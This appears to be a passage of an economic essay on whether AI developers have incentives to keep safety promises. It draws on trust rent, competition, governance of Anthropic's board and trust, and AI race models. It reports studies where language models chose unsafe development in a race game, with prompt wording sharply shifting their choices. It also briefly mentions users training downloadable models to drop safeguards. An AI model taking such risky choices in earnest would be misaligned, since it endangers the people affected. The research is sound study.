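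A forecast can have the same effect as a known end date. If everyone agrees that the chance of upheaval will be above 10% in every year from 2030, a developer with a patience of 0.9 can't keep a promise from then on. Customers will stop paying for promises, so 2029 becomes the last year in which the developer can earn anything from being trusted.

### If transformative AI is near

*Transformative AI* usually means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A developer that expects it soon has reason to doubt that today's customer relationships will last. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

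Forecasts of this kind usually give a date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. If the chance is the same every year, even odds within five years mean about 13% a year, which lowers δ from 0.9 to 0.78, too low for the promise to hold. With even odds within ten years, the chance is about 7% a year and the promise still holds. The cutoff is a little over seven years.

This argument assumes that transformative AI would make trust worthless, but trust could become more valuable if governments allowed only developers with a good record to run the most powerful systems. A developer that expected this would have more reason to be careful now. But if the first developer to build such a system no longer needed customers, the developer most likely to get there first would have the least reason to keep its promises.

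Fear of extinction lowers δ much less than fear of being overtaken. Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. A 10% chance works out to a little over 1% a year, which would reduce δ only from 0.9 to 0.89. Someone who believes that estimate also has a stronger reason to be careful than protecting next year's sales, which is avoiding extinction itself.

### Airlines and supermarkets short of money

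Economists can't observe a company's δ directly, but they can study companies in financial trouble. These companies need cash now and may not survive, so both parts of δ should be low.

Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Less profitable airlines, especially the smaller ones, tended to have higher rates of accidents and lesser incidents. This doesn't prove that they cut safety spending, because bad management could cause both low profits and accidents.

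Phillips and Sertsios (2013) looked at late flights and mishandled bags in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* Service got worse when airlines were in financial distress, but it was better in bankruptcy than in distress. An American airline can keep flying in bankruptcy while the court holds off its creditors. One plausible reading is that this protection lets the airline think about keeping its customers again.

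In *Running on Empty?*, Matsa (2011) used data collected for the American consumer price index to see how often supermarkets ran out of goods. Supermarkets that took on a lot of debt ran out more often. Matsa concluded that they were saving cash for their debt payments, even though this could drive away loyal customers. An AI developer with heavy debts should be more tempted to skip safety tests than a supermarket is to let its stock run out, because shoppers notice an empty shelf immediately, while hardly anyone outside the developer would notice a missing test.

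### Reactors that changed hands

These studies might suggest that owners who care about profit neglect safety. Hausman (2014) tested a similar claim in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*. After American states restructured their electricity markets, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety.

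Hausman compared changes in safety at reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not. The sales did not make reactors less safe, and some measures improved. This is probably because a reactor earns nothing while shut down, so an owner who wants profit also wants to prevent the faults that would stop it. Federal inspectors also kept monitoring the plants after the sales.

The new owners wanted profit but were not desperate for cash, so the result is consistent with the studies of airlines and supermarkets. It suggests that an AI developer's desire for profit is less worrying than a shortage of money. But it covers only problems common enough to measure, such as fires, and cannot show whether the new owners did enough to prevent a meltdown. An AI developer similarly has a commercial reason to stop an agent from deleting customers' files, but much less of one to prepare for a catastrophe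 that may never happen.

### How long the money lasts

Anthropic was in no immediate danger of running out of money in late 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that its share sale, which closed on 20 November, raised about $119.5 billion, including $26 billion from seven technology companies. Zinner (2026) writes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company expected to keep about $117 billion of that. Mowshowitz put the money it already had at $131 billion. Together, the $117 billion and the $131 billion are about three and a half times the $70.7 billion of contractual commitments that fall due in the year after 30 September.

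The longer-term commitments are much larger. Zinner puts them at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, and at that rate the commitments equal more than 13 years of revenue. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion in future leases. These bills come due whether or not sales grow as planned, as a supermarket's debt payments do.

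Accounts of Anthropic's profits differ. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Mowshowitz calls it profitable and reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. He attributes a reported loss of about $80 billion to an accounting rule that made the company revalue some notes when its shares rose. Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) cites an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months, which is fairly close to breaking even.

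OpenAI looks more exposed. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that the company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of $10 billion. Because OpenAI loses more than it takes in, it depends on investors to keep going. If they lost confidence, it could soon be in the position of the distressed airlines, or of GM, which broke its promises to suppliers after its heavy losses of 1991.

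Mills (2026) argues in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that stock market listings make this pressure worse, because a company valued in the trillions has to keep offering better models to justify its price. But a high price also gives shareholders a reason to protect the company's future. Fortune's Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, put Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion. Since the company is roughly breaking even, nearly all of that value depends on future profits.

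Growth can therefore offset a lot of risk. With a 15% yearly chance of upheaval, the imaginary developer would keep its promise after all if its trust rent grew by 7% a year, even if the cost of safety grew just as fast. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter. But customers may be buying more because the models are better, and revenue from those sales would not depend on the company's promises.

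### Who can make Anthropic wait

Anthropic has legal protection from impatient shareholders because it is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against those of other people it affects and a stated public purpose. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, describes a July ruling by a Delaware court that directors of an ordinary corporation must focus solely on shareholders' wealth, while directors of a public benefit corporation "must balance" it with other interests. This makes it easier for Anthropic's board to defend a costly delay, but doesn't oblige the board to choose one.

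The founders also have a majority of the votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Selling more stock can't reduce that percentage. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The special share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

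Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Each would still keep shares worth about $4 billion, so the pledge reduces their financial temptation but doesn't remove it.

Founder control could determine whether a company keeps its promise. Suppose the founders have a patience of 0.95 and the public shareholders a patience of 0.85, with a 5% chance of upheaval each year. Under the founders, δ is 0.90 and the company keeps its promise, while under the public shareholders δ is 0.81 and the promise fails. But if the chance of upheaval rises to 15%, the promise fails under the founders too, since their votes protect the company from impatient owners but can't stop a rival from overtaking it.

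Anthropic also told investors that it had held back its most capable model until it had adequate safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors." Gadinis quotes this from a founders' letter in the prospectus. Investors who bought shares after reading the letter have less reason to complain about the next delay. Mowshowitz, however, thinks the prospectus as a whole greatly downplays both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

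### Who can overrule the trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of up to five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, so their influence comes mainly from choosing directors and giving advice.

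In the autumn of 2026, the trust was entitled to that majority but did not have it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found in early October that the trust had left one of its four board seats empty. The directors it had chosen made up only half of a six-person board, and under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could usually break a tie. The seat was still empty in late October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage.

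Employees can also limit the trust's power. 凤凰网 reports that for one of the trust's four seats, a board committee can reject the trust's choice of director and let employees vote on it. The same applies if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. If employees sided with the founders, the trust could freely choose only three directors, as many as the founders elect. This is probably part of what Mowshowitz means when he says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

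There may be other ways around it. The charter that loops examined did not let shareholders override the trust, but the trust agreement was not public, and loops presumed that it allowed some large majority of shareholders to dissolve the trust.

The trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms, so they are fairly independent of shareholders. Their independence from management is less certain. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become an Anthropic executive. He may have been entirely independent while he served, but a trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason not to annoy the people who could offer it. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts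 on the character of those individuals."

Directors with formal power can also lose to people who have no vote on the board. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its right to fire Sam Altman, but he was back four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors. An independent review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety.

OpenAI has since given its overseers clearer powers. Its nonprofit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, and a foundation committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker reports that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, although the committee's chair does not.

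Anthropic's suppliers and lenders have similar influence. The seven technology companies that bought shares in November got no vote on general matters, but several of them have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner notes that these contracts don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Suppliers and lenders would have more influence if Anthropic ran short of cash, because the founders, who can outvote shareholders, can't make anyone lend the company money.

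Lévesque compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three favour financial interest when their mission conflicts with the market, whatever their legal structure. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is hard to fit into that pattern. So is the delay it announced in November, after her report came out, although the rise in its share price suggests that the delay may have cost its owners little. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests testing whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic has not yet faced that test as a public company. It announced the November delay less than two weeks after raising more than $100 billion.

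## Does competition from new developers weaken or strengthen the incentive?

Even a developer with patient owners may stop its safety work if new competitors take the profit that made the work worthwhile. In the baseline case, the imaginary developer keeps its promise only while its trust rent is at least 10.4 a year, about half of the 20 it starts with.

The developer's trust rent can halve even if it loses only a third of its customers. Before paying for safety, the developer earns 30 a year from being trusted. If new competitors take a third of its customers and the rest keep paying the same price, the 30 falls to 20. The safety work still costs 10, because a developer has to test a model just as thoroughly for 200 customers as for 300. That leaves a trust rent of 10, so the developer stops the work. If the cost of safety had also fallen by a third, the developer would have kept its promise.

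But customers can't punish a developer by leaving if they have nowhere else to go. Competition lowers a developer's profit both while customers trust it and after they stop. The trust rent is the gap between these two profits, and in this invented example it first rises with competition and then falls.

| Competitors | Yearly profit while trusted | Yearly profit once distrusted | Trust rent | Promise at the baseline |
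| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 95 | 5 | Broken |
| A few | 60 | 35 | 25 | Kept |
| Many | 8 | 0 | 8 | Broken |

### Somewhere else to go

Customers who are sure a company is careful tend to blame its failures on bad luck, which gives the company less reason to be careful. *Reputation and Competition* (Hörner, 2002) shows how competitors can prevent this. In the model, good companies can choose to work hard and bad ones never do. Hard work makes a good result more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

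A customer who gets one bad result from a company with a long record may still think the company is almost certainly good. But a competitor that has never failed its customers is slightly more likely to be good, so she switches. Even a company with an excellent reputation therefore has to keep working hard.

New companies lose money at first and later charge a premium. In the simplest version of the model, the premium eventually settles at

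c × interest rate ÷ ((α − β)/α),

where c is the cost of hard work, α is the chance of a good result with hard work and β is the chance without it. At a δ of 0.9, the interest rate is about 11%. If customers learn only about accidents, α is 99%, β is 97% and the premium is 55 a year. Adding the 10% outside check lowers β to 87.3% and the premium to about 9.4. The imaginary developer needs slightly more, 10.4, because in Hörner's model the companies that survive also pick up customers from those that fail.

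Under this discipline, some careful companies lose all their customers through bad luck. It also fails in the simplest version of the model if switching involves any expense or trouble. Once customers are nearly certain that every remaining company is good, a single failure changes their opinion too little to justify leaving. Reputation is also harder to sustain if customers stay with a disappointing company in return for a lower price.

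A single competitor may be enough to let customers credibly threaten to leave. Rob and Sekiguchi (2004), in *Reputation and Turnover*, study a market with two companies, in which customers switch to the other when quality falls below the level they will tolerate.

### Why customers might believe a discount

In explaining the price premium, Shapiro assumed that customers would avoid a new company with a low price because they would expect poor quality. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, argues that sensible customers would not always expect this. The imaginary developer saves the same 10 by skipping its safety work whatever price it charges this year. Its reason to do the work is the rent it expects later, so customers can still trust it when it temporarily cuts its price.

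Suppose the developer gives up 15 this year in discounts and wins customers who add 5 a year to its trust rent from next year on. At the baseline, that extra rent is worth about 41 today, so the discount is profitable. The extra rent also gives the developer more reason to keep its promise. But its competitors can make the same calculation, and if they all keep cutting prices, none will earn the future premium that made the discounts believable. Kranton finds that in this situation no high-quality equilibrium exists unless companies also punish one another for cutting prices.

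The result holds only if a discount wins enough lasting business to pay for itself. If it attracted bargain hunters who stayed for only a year, the developer would be tempted to cheat them, so customers would be right to distrust the offer. The danger is therefore greatest when customers are easy to win and tend to stay. This could be true of a young market in which businesses are choosing the AI model they will build their products around.

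Kranton uses this theory to explain why guilds restricted competition as well as inspecting their members' goods. German butchers' guilds, for example, banned worm-eaten meat from sausages. Many European guilds limited how many apprentices a member could employ and forbade work after nightfall. The American Medical Association later restricted entry to medicine. Doctors' average real incomes more than doubled in the early twentieth century, and the average quality of care improved. But keeping out untrained doctors would have improved care even if it had not raised doctors' incomes.

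In Kranton's model, a company that cuts quality earns nothing afterwards, so extra competitors cannot make its punishment worse. In *Imperfect competition and commitment* (Bar-Isaac, 2004), the company can go on selling a worse product, and competitors reduce what it earns from doing so. In one numerical example, the company can credibly promise high quality only if it has between 3 and 23 competitors. In another, a company with three competitors would be better off with a fourth, because customers would then have reason to believe its promise.

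Those numbers are not a guide to the right number of AI developers, because in the first example high quality is barely better than low quality, and next year's profit is worth only about half as much as this year's. Bar-Isaac's assumption about what happens after a company breaks a promise fits AI better than Kranton's, since a developer with a strong model could keep selling it even if nobody trusted the developer. His assumption about costs fits AI less well, because in his model a company with fewer customers saves less by cheating, whereas an AI developer saves roughly the same amount however many customers it has.

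### What happened when another coffee mill opened nearby

*Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2020) surveys nearly all of the 214 coffee mills operating in Rwanda in 2012, along with farmers near them. Coffee cherries must be processed within hours of picking, so mills compete mainly with other nearby mills. The average mill had six competitors within 10 km.

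Mills and farmers rely on promises that they can't enforce in court. Before the harvest, a mill may lend farmers money or farm supplies in return for their promise to sell it their cherries. Farmers also deliver some cherries on credit, and the mill pays the rest of the price after the harvest, which helps farmers who have no good way to save. A mill may also help a farmer with an unexpected expense later in the year.

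Areas with skilled farmers, for instance, might attract more mills, so comparing mills that had many competitors with mills that had few would be misleading. To avoid this problem, Macchiavello and Morjaria used a method that engineers designed in the early 2000s to find good sites for mills, based on features such as springs, roads and the number of coffee trees. Nobody had fully applied the method because the necessary map data did not exist, so the researchers assembled the data and scored every square kilometre of the country.

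They then compared mills whose surroundings were equally suitable for mills within 5 km but differed between 5 and 10 km away. Good sites in that outer ring attract competitors but should not otherwise affect the mill. A later survey supported this assumption, since farmers near better sites did not have better access to other jobs or savings accounts.

One extra competitor lowered an index of informal promises between a mill and its farmers by 0.28 standard deviations, with declines before, during and after the harvest. The mill received fewer coffee cherries, and deliveries became less predictable. Its cost of producing a kilogram of coffee rose by 4.6%. The quality of the coffee also fell, mainly in ways that depend on how carefully farmers grow and pick it.

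With another buyer, the price farmers received for cherries rose by only about 1%. Because they could no longer rely on payments after the harvest, they processed more coffee at home and sold it later when they needed cash. Home-processed coffee earns less, and their revenue from coffee fell by about 8%.

Some farmers had more reason to take a mill's loan and then sell to its new competitor. But promises also weakened between mills and farmers who could not reach that competitor. Macchiavello and Morjaria explain this with a discount factor that, like the imaginary developer's, depends on both patience and the chance of survival. A mill that loses business is more likely to close or change hands, so its promises are worth less to every farmer.

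The second explanation carries over to AI better than the first. A customer who moves to another developer usually breaks no promise, but the developer it leaves has less future profit to protect. The harm to the mills' promises also grew faster once there were more than about four competitors. This fits Macchiavello and Morjaria's theory that a mill's promises hold until competition passes a certain level, which differs between mills. They caution that they measured the effect of one more competitor on mills that already had six on average, so their results don't show that a monopoly would be better. *Acquisitions, Management, and Efficiency in Rwanda's Coffee Industry* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2022) reports that exporters have since bought many of the mills and formed them into groups.

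Competition had better results in Sierra Leone's ice trade, where Ghani and Reed (2017) found that the entry of new ice makers made fishermen more productive and lowered the price of fish. Macchiavello and Morjaria suggest that sellers in such a market may compete by giving buyers more credit, whereas in Rwanda both sides made promises they could break. AI does not closely match either trade, because the seller makes the main promise and the buyer usually pays in advance.

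### When good workers are scarce

In the laboratory labour market described earlier, Brown and colleagues found nearly the same average effort whether jobs or workers were scarce. An AI developer is like the worker in this experiment because it decides how much effort to put in after its customer has agreed to pay. Going from few developers to many is therefore like going from a shortage of workers to a shortage of jobs.

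When workers were scarce, they could shirk and then move to a firm that knew nothing about their past. Brown and colleagues found that firms still kept them working hard by paying good workers more than the going wage. Competition did little to reduce effort as long as workers who performed well had something they wanted to keep, either a high wage or a scarce job.

The Rwandan mills show what can happen when competition reduces that reward. But the firms in the experiment saw exactly how much effort each of their workers had made, an advantage that AI customers don't have.

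### Who pays for the safety of a chatbot?

AI developers often sell their models to businesses that compete with one another. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of travel agencies that use the same model in their chatbots. An agency can lose money if its chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a trip. In Tsoy's model of this market, the developer first chooses how much safety training to do and then bargains with each agency over a fee. The agencies can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers.

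Competition generally makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency that has fewer accidents gains partly by taking business from the others, which adds nothing to that total. Suppose there are five agencies, their services are halfway between unrelated and identical, and doubling the training data halves the cost of accidents. Tsoy's formulas then put each agency's safety training about 53% above the level that would maximise industry profit.

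Adding competitors can still make the chatbots less safe. With ten agencies instead of five, each agency's safety level would be about 19% lower, because each would do less business and so gain less from preventing accidents. The exception is when the developer does so much training that the agencies have no reason to add their own. That becomes more likely as the number of agencies grows, because the developer's training helps all of them.

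The developer may still invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit through its fees. In one version of the model, a developer that receives half the benefit does only a quarter of the safety training that would maximise the industry's profit. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for more training, but each negotiates its fee separately.

Tsoy considers only everyday errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic risks. An agency has a reason to prevent bad advice about cancellations but much less reason to stop its chatbot from helping someone attack a stranger. The main model also assumes that the agencies are alike, that AI does not drive any of them out of business, and that accidents do not directly damage the developer's reputation.

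Tsoy also considers what happens if agencies can turn to another developer or a model that anyone can download. The fees fall, but the developer invests as much in safety as before. The argument that a lower trust rent weakens the incentive doesn't apply in Tsoy's model, because the developer has already done the safety training when the agencies negotiate, and they know how much it did. The developer has no promise to break, so it doesn't need a rent to keep it honest. Tsoy's result is plausible for errors that buyers can measure before they pay, but the size of the rent still matters for work they can't see.

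### When customers blame the whole industry

A developer depends on its own reputation and also on *collective reputation*, the standing of the whole industry, which each member's conduct affects. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), the economist Jean Tirole explains that when outsiders know little about an individual's record, they judge that person partly by the group. A newcomer to a distrusted group therefore gains little from behaving well, so the group's bad reputation can last long after the people who earned it have left.

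In a passage that Kranton quotes, a historian describes craftsmen in fourteenth-century Fez protesting against a dishonest colleague, "for the dishonor he incurred might affect them." Many guilds there displayed defective goods in public with the maker's name, which helped buyers blame the individual rather than the whole trade.

Suppose there are five AI developers, and an accident at any one of them makes customers stop trusting all five. At the baseline, a developer would spend at most 19.3 to keep its promise. If the other four are careful, that maximum falls to about 14, because the developer can now lose the trust rent through an accident at one of them. If the other four skip their safety work, it falls to about 8.8, which is less than the safety work costs, so the fifth developer skips it too.

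If customers blame only the developer that had the accident, its competitors may gain its customers. That gives the competitors more to lose by being careless, as in Hörner's model. If customers instead blame the technology that all the developers sell, the accident hurts the competitors too.

A Chinese milk scandal shows how far the damage can spread. In 2008, hundreds of thousands of children became ill from milk contaminated with melamine, an industrial chemical that makes watered-down milk seem richer in protein. Bai, Gazze and Wang (2022), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, found that export revenue at the companies with contaminated products fell by 84% relative to the trend in Chinese industry. The effect on other Chinese dairy companies was almost two-thirds as large. Companies cleared by government inspectors did no better than uninspected ones.

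Foreign buyers in the dairy study could get milk from another country. An AI customer who lost faith in every developer would have to stop using AI, which many businesses would be reluctant to do, so an accident at one developer might hurt the others' sales less. But customers have some reason to see a shared problem, since both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems in 2026. The dairy study also suggests that passing an inspection may not protect a careful developer if customers distrust the inspector.

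### Cheap models and expensive promises

Some AI developers release models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. In late 2026, the best of these are Chinese and somewhat behind the leading American models overall, although American companies offer downloadable models too. Downloadable models can be much cheaper to use. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said his company relied heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and called it good, fast and cheap.

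A cheap competitor does not necessarily reduce the trust rent. Suppose a customer pays 50 more a year for a leading developer's model than for a downloadable one, 40 because the leading model is more capable and 10 because she trusts its developer. If the downloadable model improves until the difference in capability is worth only 20 to her, the leading developer has to cut its price by 20. But it can still charge 10 for trust, so it would lose as much as before if it broke its promise.

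A competitor she trusts equally is more dangerous, because it can compete away the 10 as well. A downloadable model could do the same if it became so good or so cheap that even customers who care about safety preferred it. Lower profits can also weaken a developer's promises by making it less likely to survive, as they did for the Rwandan mills.

A cautious buyer can test the exact copy of a downloadable model that she will use, and the publisher can't secretly change it. But the publisher also can't monitor what people do with the model or withdraw it after discovering a danger, and users can train it to ignore its safeguards. If the download is free, the publisher has no sales of the model to lose, though it may want a good reputation to help sell other services. Reputation therefore probably does less to protect strangers from a downloadable model than from one that customers can use only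 through its developer.

Customers can punish carelessness more easily when switching developers is easier, but Tsoy notes that without any obstacle to switching, developers would compete on price until they earned nothing from their customers. They would then lose no profit when customers left. A developer has the most reason to be careful when its customers would leave over a broken safety promise but not for a rival's small discount.

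Market prices are weak evidence of how many customers will pay for safety, because developers sell safety and capability together. If a bank chooses an expensive model over a free one, it may want better code, a supplier it can sue or a lower risk of leaking data. The bank is paying for safety only in the last case, and even then it could switch to a cheaper supplier that offered the same protection.

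## What does a sudden gain in capability do to the bargain?

So far, the imaginary developer has gained the same 10 every year by skipping its safety work. A *capability jump*, a sudden large gain in what an AI system can do, could make that gain much larger in one year. If the developer's researchers discover how to build a far better model, a competitor might start selling a similar one during the few months that testing takes. But the trust the developer would lose by cheating is worth only what customers will pay in later years, which may be no more than before.

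### A boom is the best time to cheat

In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) studied the same problem in a group of companies that keep their prices high without a contract. They explain that the temptation to cut prices is often greatest when demand is high. A company that slightly undercuts the others takes their customers, so its gain depends on current demand. The others punish it by returning to competition, and the profit it loses as a result depends on average demand in later years.

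An earlier version, Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, gives the algebra. With five companies, undercutting earns a company about four times its usual share of the year's profit. At a δ of 0.9, the punishment costs it nine times its average yearly share. The agreement therefore holds until a boom lifts the year's profit above 2.25 times the average. With more companies or a lower δ, a smaller boom is enough to break it.

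In the model, everyone sees the boom, so the companies lower their price just enough that none is tempted to cheat. Rotemberg and Saloner found support for this in the American railways of the 1880s and in cement, whose price tended to fall when demand was strong. A later test on American manufacturing, *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, found little sign of price wars in booms or recessions, although industries with high profit margins showed some of the pattern the model predicts.

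An AI developer could also respond to a boom by promising less. OpenAI's and Anthropic's exceptions for reckless rivals work a little like this. But while customers get lower prices when a cartel relaxes its agreement, a developer that relaxes its safety promise during a capability jump does less testing of a model nobody yet understands well.

### Passing gains and lasting ones

In the baseline case, the developer keeps its promise until the one-time gain from skipping the safety work exceeds 19.3, about double the normal gain of 10. Whether the developer breaks its promise after a jump in capability depends on how the jump changes both that gain and the trust rent.

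| What the jump does | Gain from skipping the work now | Yearly trust rent afterwards | Largest gain the developer would turn down | Promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10 | 20 | 19.3 | Kept |
| Raises the gain for one year | 25 | 20 | 19.3 | Broken |
| Raises the gain and the trust rent for good | 25 | 50 | 48.3 | Kept |
| Raises only the later trust rent | 10 | 50 | 48.3 | Kept |
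| Halves the later trust rent | 10 | 10 | 9.7 | Broken |

If the gain and the trust rent grow by the same proportion and the increases last, the bargain stays the same. A jump that makes AI more useful for decades could even strengthen the promise, because the developer would have more business to protect.

A lasting lead is much more dangerous than a single good year. Suppose that skipping safety work this year puts the developer permanently ahead of its rivals, and that it would keep the profit from this lead even if customers stopped trusting it. A lead worth just over 1 a year, starting next year, is enough to make the developer break its promise. Added up over all later years, the lead is worth about 9.3 today, which brings the total gain to 19.3. The developer weighs a guaranteed lead against an 11.7-percentage-point increase in the chance of losing its customers' trust.

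Customers who can see a jump coming could refuse to pay for safety that year, overlook whatever happens in it, and trust the developer again afterwards. This would do little damage to the developer's promise in ordinary years. If each year had a one in ten chance of bringing a jump, the most the developer would give up to keep its promise in an ordinary year would fall from 19.3 to 17.5. If half of all years brought one, it would fall to about 10.1, which is just enough to sustain the promise. Strangers would not be protected, because they would still be exposed to an untested model in the years when models changed most.

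A developer may know for months that it has a much better model before its customers find out. Until then, customers would keep paying for a promise that the developer no longer had a reason to keep. Telling everyone sooner would help customers but could alarm rivals. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts warn in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* that openness about capabilities could intensify competition, while openness about safety methods is more plausibly good for everyone.

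### When coming first is worth almost everything

Rival developers can also keep one another careful. Each tests its models properly as long as the others do, and if one stops, the others stop too and all of them lose. This is a repeated game like the cartel's, so it works only if later rounds are worth protecting. If the first company to build a very powerful system wins nearly everything, the others have no later round in which to punish it.

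Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early model of such a race. They assumed that the first very powerful AI would transform the world, so each team wants to finish first and skimps on safety to do so. Han and colleagues point out that the model leaves out how teams might change their behaviour as the race goes on.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models the race as a series of steps. In its main example, two developers need about 100 steps to reach a prize of 10,000. Working safely costs 1 per step. Working unsafely costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast. At each step the two also split an income of 4 in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first takes the prize, and they share it if they tie. But a developer that wins by working unsafely may have a disaster that wipes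 out all its earnings.

If the chance of that disaster is 50%, a developer's average earnings per step are as follows.

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer works safely | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer works unsafely | 76.2 | 38.5 |

A developer earns more by working unsafely, whatever its rival does. Both therefore work unsafely and each earn 38.5, although they would have earned 51 each if both had worked safely.

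Han and colleagues find this conflict when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Below 33%, both developers earn more when both take the risk. Above 78%, disaster is so likely that developers choose to be safe without outside pressure. Between about 66% and 78%, a developer no longer gains by working unsafely if its rival is sure to be safe. But it still does better by working unsafely if it thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so mistrust alone is enough to lead both to take the risk.

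A jump in capability that makes shortcuts more effective shifts the whole range upwards. If working unsafely were three times as fast instead of 1.5 times, the conflict would run from a 67% to an 89% chance of disaster, and developers would restrain themselves only above 89%. The model also counts only the developers' own earnings, so its finding that risk-taking is the better choice at a 20% chance of disaster leaves out the harm to everyone else.

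Voluntary pledges with penalties for breaking them reduce the conflict in the same model, but someone has to be able to impose the penalties.

### People and language models in the same race

Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a short version of this race online. Data on 341 participants are public. In each round, two players simultaneously chose between safe and unsafe development, with the same step-by-step payoffs. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so players didn't know which round would be the last.

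The player in front at the end won 100, or the two players split it if they tied. A winner who had been unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk of losing everything, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk. The loser kept the income from each round and faced no risk.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length, a player could expect these totals.

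| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both safe throughout | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, rival always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Unsafe throughout, rival always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both unsafe throughout | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A developer that takes a single shortcut can beat a rival that never takes any, with little risk even in the most dangerous version. Racing recklessly all the way is a bad idea when the risk is 60% or 90%, but getting slightly ahead is always tempting. The rival can see this happen and respond.

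A theoretical benchmark based on the experiment predicted that unsafe choices would fall from 98% when the risk was 60% to about 2% when it was 90%. Domingos and Han compared the two groups, as they had planned in advance, and found no clear difference. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) report that further analysis found players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one or if they were behind. The amount of risk players had accepted in a separate gambling task beforehand barely predicted their choices in the race.

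In August 2026, Pham and colleagues ran the same game on seven language models, collected 60 records of play from each, and compared the models' first five rounds with those of 340 people.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but the people's records varied much more than most of the models' did. Describing the company's executive in the prompt as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

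Language models may not follow the game well. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues therefore warn against treating a model's moves as evidence of strategy. If a developer let a model plan its testing schedule, the wording of the model's instructions might affect the schedule as much as the danger does.

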